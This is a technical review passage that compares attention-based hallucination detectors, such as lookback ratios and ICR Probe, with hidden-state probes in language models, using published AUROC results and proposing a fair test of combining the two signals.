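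Using a second model's attention to detect a closed model's errors makes most sense when a text is supplied, because both models have the same evidence. When no text is supplied, the second model's attention to "Michael Jordan" may reflect what it learned about him in training, which can differ from what the closed model learned. Testing whether the second model's signals predict the closed model's errors therefore requires correctness labels for the closed model's own answers.

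## Testing whether attention adds anything to a residual-stream probe

A developer who can record attention weights can usually record hidden states too, and hidden states are easier to collect. A residual-stream probe needs one vector from one layer, works with fast attention code and doesn't require anyone to mark constraint tokens. An attention-feature detector is worth the extra effort only if it does something the probe can't. There are four possibilities:

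- It ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably when each detector works alone.
- It improves the ranking when a classifier uses hidden states and attention together.
- It keeps working on a new dataset or task where the probe fails.
- It helps to show which condition in the question, or which part of the source, the error concerns.

We can't infer much about the others from a result on one of these. Suppose a hidden-state probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and an attention-feature detector has 0.70. Assume also that each detector's scores are normally distributed, with equal variance for right and wrong answers. Using both still gives 0.80 if the attention score is only a noisier copy of the probe's score, but about 0.84 if the two scores are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. So a detector with a lower AUROC than the probe can still be worth adding.

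### What the architecture implies

A head computes its attention weights from hidden states, using matrices that stay fixed after training. Let $X$ stand for the hidden states of all tokens at the input to a layer, $A$ for that layer's attention weights, and $Y$ for whether the answer is correct. Because $X$ determines $A$,

$$I(Y; A \mid X) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information $A$ adds about $Y$ once $X$ is known. An ideal probe that used the hidden states of every token would therefore gain nothing from the attention weights.

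Most probes used in practice get much less input than that, often only the last token's vector at one layer. To compute its weight on "Jordan", an attention head needs the key at "Jordan", which isn't part of the vector at "in". Suppose two prompts about different players give "in" the same vector before some layer, and a head in that layer gives two other tokens a score of 1 each. If the head gives the player's name a score of 2 in one prompt and 0 in the other, the name's attention weight is 0.58 in the first and 0.16 in the second. A detector that reads this weight can therefore distinguish two prompts that a probe on the vector at "in" before that layer can't.

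The probe can recover part of the difference one layer later, because the layer adds the head's output to the vector at "in". But that output mixes the weight with the content, so a large weight on a short vector can produce the same output as a small weight on a long one. In the smallest Llama-2 model, the last token of a 1,000-token prompt has 32,000 attention weights in each layer. The layer sums the weighted contributions into 4,096 numbers, so many different sets of weights can give the same result.

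Attention weights might help even a probe that sees every position. An attention score multiplies the hidden states of two tokens with each other. A linear probe cannot compute this product, however much training data it has, because it only multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A larger network could learn to compute it, but would need many labelled answers to reproduce a calculation that the language model has already done. The hidden states of a 1,000-token text contain about 4.1 million numbers per layer, compared with 1,024 lookback ratios for the whole model.

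The architectural argument therefore rules out a benefit from adding attention only for an ideal probe with unlimited data. Experiments are needed to determine whether attention helps a linear probe that reads one token and is trained on a few thousand answers.

### Attention probes that don't read attention weights

Some detectors have "attention" in their name but don't use the language model's attention weights. CLAP (2025) is one example. Such a probe learns its own attention over the hidden states. In the simplest form, it computes

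$$\beta_t = \frac{e^{u \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{u \cdot x_s}}, \qquad z = \sum_t \beta_t x_t, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$, and $u$, $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters. The vector $u$ determines how much weight each token gets in the prediction. If $u \cdot x_t$ is 2 at a date in the answer and 0 at the only two other tokens, the date gets 79% of the weight, regardless of how much attention the language model's own heads gave it.

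Good results from a probe that learns which token positions to use are evidence that hidden states predict errors, not that attention features do. Such a probe is also a harder baseline for attention features to beat than a last-token probe, because it can use an informative token in the middle of an answer even if the model has not moved that information to the last token. If it also receives the prompt's hidden states, it has access to the keys, which a last-token probe lacks.

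### Comparisons on a single dataset

Chuang and colleagues compared their lookback ratios with hidden states from layers 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the same answers and the same type of classifier. The table shows AUROCs for layer 28.

| Training → test | Marked spans: hidden states | Marked spans: lookback ratio | Windows: hidden states | Windows: lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
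| Questions → questions | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.973 | 0.871 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.577 | 0.661 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.847 | 0.820 | 0.588 | 0.660 |

When the training and test data came from the same task, hidden states did better than the lookback ratio by about 0.10 on eight-token windows. On marked spans, the two did equally well for questions, and the lookback ratio did better for summaries.

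The window scores for hidden states look suspicious. Windows should be harder to classify than marked spans, because a window can contain both supported and unsupported words. The lookback ratio scored lower on windows in both tasks, as expected, but hidden states scored higher, rising from 0.833 to 0.952 on summaries.

Overlap between neighbouring windows would explain this if windows from one answer fell into both halves of the data, which the paper doesn't rule out. A probe with 4,096 inputs is better at memorising near-copies than one with 1,024. The amount of training data could also explain it without leakage, since sliding a window over every answer yields many more examples than the marked spans do, and a larger probe benefits more from extra data. Splitting the data by source document would show which explanation is right.

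All these scores come from single runs, without confidence intervals. A sample output that Chuang and colleagues published with their code lists 0.872 for the lookback ratio on marked spans of summaries, while their paper reports 0.888, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of one or two hundredths in the table therefore mean little.

Matys and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested hidden states as a baseline for their passage-sum detector. With Llama-2, the probe on layer 28 had a cross-validation AUROC of 0.946 on Natural Questions and 0.981 on CNN/DailyMail. On a second dataset for each task, its AUROC fell to 0.727 (HotpotQA) and 0.691 (XSum). The passage sum scored lower than the probe in cross-validation, at 0.799 and 0.885, but about the same on the second datasets, at 0.723 and 0.706. Overlapping windows may have inflated the cross-validation scores here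 too.

Overlap does not explain all of the hidden-state advantage, however. When trained on Natural Questions, a probe on Gemma-2-9B's final layer scored 0.824 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.729 for the passage sum over all heads. HotpotQA was entirely new data, so shared windows can't explain that gap.

### When another model wrote the errors

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, report a clearer advantage for hidden states. They ran one model on text that another had written, and trained a linear probe on that first model's hidden state at the final full stop. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the final sentences for 1,000 CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 XSum examples, either keeping strictly to the article or, when asked, adding an invented detail. They also built ContraTales, 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, as when a bald character goes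 for a haircut.

The probe had an F1 score of 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum, 5 to 8 points above a logistic regression on lookback ratios. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75 ± 0.04 and the regression scored 0.48 ± 0.11.

The news scores are probably too optimistic. A sentence written to include a made-up detail may differ in style from one written to be faithful, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can pick up such patterns. ContraTales is more informative about the lookback ratio because a contradiction can occur even when the model attends to the source. For example, the model may attend strongly to an earlier sentence about baldness when it processes one about a haircut.

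The probe's ContraTales scores are less impressive than its lead over the lookback ratio suggests. If half of the stories contain a contradiction, a detector that flags every story gets an F1 of 0.67. The lookback ratio scored below that, and the probe scored only moderately above it. The score rose to 0.84 with a larger reader model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared hidden states with attention in three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models were quantized, which means they stored each parameter with fewer bits (four here) so that they fit on a cheap graphics card. The test used 400 items per dataset, and both the right and wrong answers came from the dataset, not the model. The attention measure was the entropy of the last answer token's attention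 weights, averaged over the heads of one layer. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three models.

| Dataset | Linear probe, best layer | Attention entropy, best of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.90–0.92 | 0.49–0.60 |
| HaluEval (questions with supplied facts) | above 0.99 | 0.87–0.94 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.58–0.69 |
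| Simple generated statements | above 0.99 | 0.64–0.77 |

This is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of signal, because the probe learned thousands of coefficients from labelled answers, while the entropy is a single number that involves no training. Aiersilan recorded each head's entropy before averaging, so a logistic regression on those values would have been easy to run and a much better comparison.

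The perfect scores on the generated statements don't mean much either. Aiersilan built them from 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets, so 400 items must use each fact about five times on average. The split balanced the classes but didn't keep items that used the same fact in the same set, so most facts probably appeared in both the training and test sets.

The most striking attention result, 0.94 on HaluEval with Llama-3.1, came from the first layer. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the supplied facts support the answer. But each vector entering the first layer holds only its own token's embedding, so the attention weights there depend entirely on which tokens the text contains and their positions.

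A detector based on these features can respond to the length of the text, to whether the answer ends in a full stop, or to whether its last word also occurs in the supplied facts, but not to anything the model computed about the answer. A classifier that used only word frequencies did well on a benchmark that includes HaluEval, so a text-only baseline might match this result.

Cheang and colleagues made the nearest comparison for closed-book errors. Hidden states did slightly better than attention on LLaMA-3-8B's associated errors, but neither did well.

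### Comparisons on a new task

The strongest evidence for attention features comes from tests where the training and test tasks differ. In the experiments of Chuang and colleagues, the window AUROC for hidden states fell from above 0.95 to below 0.60 when the detector moved between questions and summaries, while the AUROC for the lookback ratio fell to 0.66. On marked spans, each method scored higher in one direction of transfer, by 0.02 to 0.03.

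They also checked whether the hidden-state probe had read the wrong layer. Concatenating four layers into a 16,384-dimensional input gave window AUROCs of 0.588 and 0.592 in the two directions, and averaging all 32 layers gave 0.573 and 0.592. Probes on the attention layers' outputs scored about the same, between 0.56 and 0.61. So in that experiment, reading vectors that attention had affected was not enough to match the lookback ratio.

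Two explanations remain. The ratio may have supplied information that these probes lacked, because they all read only the hidden states of the answer's tokens and not the keys of the context tokens. Or the hidden states may have contained enough information, but the probe relied on features of the training task. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training spans, which is a sign of overfitting. Chuang and colleagues gave it the same default settings as the lookback classifier, although it had four times as many inputs. A stronger penalty, chosen on a separate dataset, might have improved its transfer.

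The lookback ratio also guided decoding better than hidden states did on XSum summaries. Across the layers and chunk lengths tested, hidden states produced at most 51.2% correct summaries, while the lookback ratio produced at least 53.2%. The hidden-state probe did worse even without a change of task, since the training data were also news summaries. On Natural Questions, where the task did change, the two methods' scores overlapped.

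Matys and colleagues repeated the transfer test with four models. The next table gives the average AUROC over two test datasets in each direction. The hidden states come from eight layers below the top. The attention columns use every head, with the passage sum for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and JS-Div for the other two models.

| Model | Questions → summaries: hidden states | Questions → summaries: attention | Summaries → questions: hidden states | Summaries → questions: attention |
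|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Attention scored at least as high as hidden states in all eight comparisons, but only two of the differences exceed 0.03. Over the 16 individual test results, attention averaged 0.68 and hidden states 0.64, and attention scored higher in ten. This small lead may be somewhat inflated, because Matys and colleagues compared several attention measures on the same test sets before choosing which to report for each model.

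Changing the layer of a hidden-state probe affected results more than switching between hidden states and attention. When Gemma-2's probe used the final layer instead, training on summaries gave AUROCs of 0.32 on HotpotQA and 0.48 on Natural Questions. A score of 0.32 means the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones most of the time. The same layer had scored 0.824 on HotpotQA after training on questions, so a layer that works well for one task can do worse than chance when the task changes.

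The lookback ratio didn't have this advantage. When Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on summaries, it scored close to chance on questions, where the hidden-state probe scored 0.71 and 0.63. Chuang and colleagues found the opposite for the same model and direction of transfer. Attention features may not transfer better in general, because their advantage depends on the attention measure used and perhaps on the prompt.

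O'Neill and colleagues found that a hidden-state probe lost very little performance when they trained it on one of CNN/DailyMail and XSum and tested it on the other. The lookback ratio transferred less well. This is an easier kind of transfer because both datasets contain news, and the same model wrote the false sentences for both from the same instructions. A probe that had learned to recognise the effects of those instructions would also transfer well.

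### What happens when a detector uses both

None of the papers discussed so far compares a classifier trained on hidden states and attention together with the same classifier trained on hidden states alone. Aiersilan calls attention entropy "complementary" to the probe but didn't combine the two. On HaluEval, where the entropy did well, the probe already scored above 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement.

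Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, come closer. Their detector measures whether a token's hidden state changes in the direction that its attention weights would suggest. For each token $i$ and layer $\ell$, the program takes the change in the hidden state and projects it onto the hidden state of every token $j$:

$$p_{i,j}^{\ell} = \frac{\left(x_i^{\ell} - x_i^{\ell-1}\right) \cdot x_j^{\ell}}{\lVert x_j^{\ell} \rVert}$$

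A softmax turns these projections into shares that add up to 1. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those shares and the token's attention weights, averaged over heads. (The printed formula divides by the length of $x_i$, but the explanation below it refers to the length of $x_j$, which is the usual definition of a projection.)

Suppose a token's average attention to three tokens is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the shares from the projections are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.007. If the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the change, and a high score as a sign that the MLP contributed something beyond attention. The detector averages each layer's scores over all tokens and passes the averages to a small neural network.

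They tested how much attention contributes by replacing the attention weights with equal weights. The table shows AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Real attention weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.044 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.777 | 0.814 | 0.038 |
| HotpotQA | 0.783 | 0.841 | 0.058 |
| TriviaQA | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.028 |

The gains are consistent, but they show only that attention adds information to a very compressed summary of the hidden states. With equal weights, the score reduces to a measure of how evenly the projections are spread, so the classifier gets one number per layer. A standard probe gets thousands of numbers, which may already contain the information the attention weights added.

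Zhang and colleagues also compared ICR Probe with SAPLMA, a neural network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 to classify hidden states. Across three models and four datasets, ICR Probe had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons, and its average over all 12 was 0.025 higher. SAPLMA scored higher on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.823 against 0.768) and Llama-3 (0.765 against 0.733).

The gains were largest on SQuAD, at 0.05 to 0.10. This fits the idea that attention helps most when the answer depends on a supplied text, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. ICR Probe also had the advantage of using every layer, while SAPLMA relies on a selected one. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, AUROC dropped by an average of 8.6% for ICR Probe and 10.2% for SAPLMA, so adding attention did little to improve transfer. CHARM, a detector by Frasca and colleagues,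 also combines attention with activations.

One finding suggests that the two signals may overlap. O'Neill and colleagues ran their hallucination probe on a million passages of general text. The passages with the lowest scores, meaning least like hallucinations, were consistently repetitive, with duplicated phrases, quoted messages or formulaic language.

They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as it began to write summaries. Steering strongly towards hallucination raised the share of hallucinated summaries to 0.86, while the repetition rate stayed below 0.05. Steering equally strongly the other way lowered it to 0.35 but raised the repetition rate to 0.84. The direction seems to track, at least partly, whether the model is repeating text it has already seen. Attention to the source may track much the same thing, in which case combining it with the probe would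 help less than their separate scores suggest.

### A fair test of the combination

The developer needs three detectors, one on hidden states, one on attention and one on both, with everything else held equal.

1. Collect the model's own answers from two datasets for the task of interest and one for a different task. Keep all answers about the same document or entity on one side of each split.
2. Train the hidden-state probe and the attention-feature detector on the same answers. Choose the layer, the heads and the strength of each penalty without using the test data.
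3. Train the combined detector on the same answers.
4. Compute the AUROC of all three on new answers from the training dataset, on the second dataset for the same task, and on the other task.
5. Calculate an interval for the difference between the combined detector and the hidden-state probe.

The obvious way to combine the features is to put the 4,096 hidden-state values and the 1,024 attention values into one regression. But a single penalty may not suit both groups, and hidden-state values can have a very different scale from lookback ratios. A simpler method trains the two detectors separately and then fits a small regression to their scores:

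$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_H s_H + \beta_A s_A$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_A$ are the log-odds from the hidden-state probe and the attention-feature detector. The regression has only three coefficients, so it can't overfit much by itself. If the attention score adds nothing, $\beta_A$ should be close to zero.

The scores that go into this regression must come from answers the two detectors weren't trained on. A hidden-state probe that fits its training answers perfectly, as Chuang and colleagues' did, looks infallible on them, so the regression would give attention no weight even if it helped on new answers. The developer can get suitable scores by dividing the training set into five parts, training the detectors on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every answer has a score.

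Two further baselines would make a positive result easier to interpret. Almost any extra input might help a probe on one layer, so the developer should try adding the hidden state from a second layer. If that helps as much as attention does, there is no reason to record attention weights. The second baseline is a probe that learns its own attention over all tokens, including those in the prompt, which would show whether the benefit comes from access to other positions. If this probe matches the combined detector, the hidden states at those positions were enough. If the combined detector still does better, the attention weights probably reflect a useful calculation that the probe failed to learn from the available data.

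The interval has to be for the difference, because two detectors tested on the same answers tend to find the same answers difficult. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\, SE_1 SE_2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. With 1,000 test answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014. If the estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±0.04. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about ±0.017, which is narrow enough to detect a gain of 0.02. In practice, the developer can resample whole documents with replacement, recompute both AUROCs each time, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

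Small test sets can't show whether attention adds anything to a residual-stream probe. Aiersilan's test sets contained 80 answers, half of them wrong. At that size, an AUROC of 0.91 has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.07, which is larger than most plausible gains from attention.

For closed-book questions, the developer should also calculate the difference separately for associated and unassociated errors. Answer probability already catches many unassociated errors, so an improvement limited to those would not help an operator much.

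### Finding where the fault lies

Detectors based on hidden states can locate an error within an answer, as those based on attention can, so attention has no special advantage here. Chuang and colleagues scored windows of eight tokens with both kinds of feature, and a program can use either set of scores to choose which phrase to check.

Scores for single words need more caution. Zhang and colleagues applied ICR Probe to individual tokens, although they had trained it on whole answers. In one example, the model gave the minimum area of a business district as "18.5 hectares" instead of 100 hectares. The probe gave "hectares" a 0.04 probability of being right, which they count as a success. But the unit was correct, and the three digits of the wrong number got 0.34, 0.99 and 0.27. The low score shows something was wrong near that word, but it doesn't identify the mistake.

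SAT Probe gives each condition of a question its own probability, so attention seems well suited to finding which condition the answer violates. A developer can also train a separate hidden-state probe for each condition. For the question about a Hemingway book from 1923 to 1939, one probe would learn from labels for the author and another from labels for the date, both using the vector at the last prompt token. If these probes predict the failed condition as well as SAT Probe does, identifying that condition isn't a reason to use attention. This comparison requires only the labels that SAT Probe already needs.

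Attention weights offer a more direct link to particular words of the source. A probe on the answer's hidden states can flag a wrong date without indicating which sentence of the article the model drew on. O'Neill and colleagues looked for such a link in the components that feed their probe. They multiplied each component's output by the gradient of the probe's score to estimate how much that output raises or lowers the score.

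On all three datasets, the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 raised the score of a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, and the MLP in layer 9 lowered it. The attention heads had effects around zero, and the highest-ranked heads differed between datasets. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that attention doesn't offer a stable signal in this set-up.

Attention can still matter to the error despite that result, because an MLP can detect a conflict with the article only after attention has brought information from the article to the token the MLP is processing. The attributions show which components write the signal that the probe reads, but not which part of the article the information came from.

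The Natural Questions data of Chuang and colleagues would allow a direct test, because each question has one document with the answer between two irrelevant ones. Suppose a head gives the right document a weight of 0.30 and the other two a total of 0.10 in one case, but gives the right document 0.05 and the other two a total of 0.35 in another. A detector that sums attention over all three documents gets 0.40 both times. Separate sums for the right and irrelevant documents could distinguish an answer based on the wrong document from one that misuses the right document. To confirm the diagnosis, the developer can remove the document with the most attention and check whether the answer changes, then repeat this with another document as a control.
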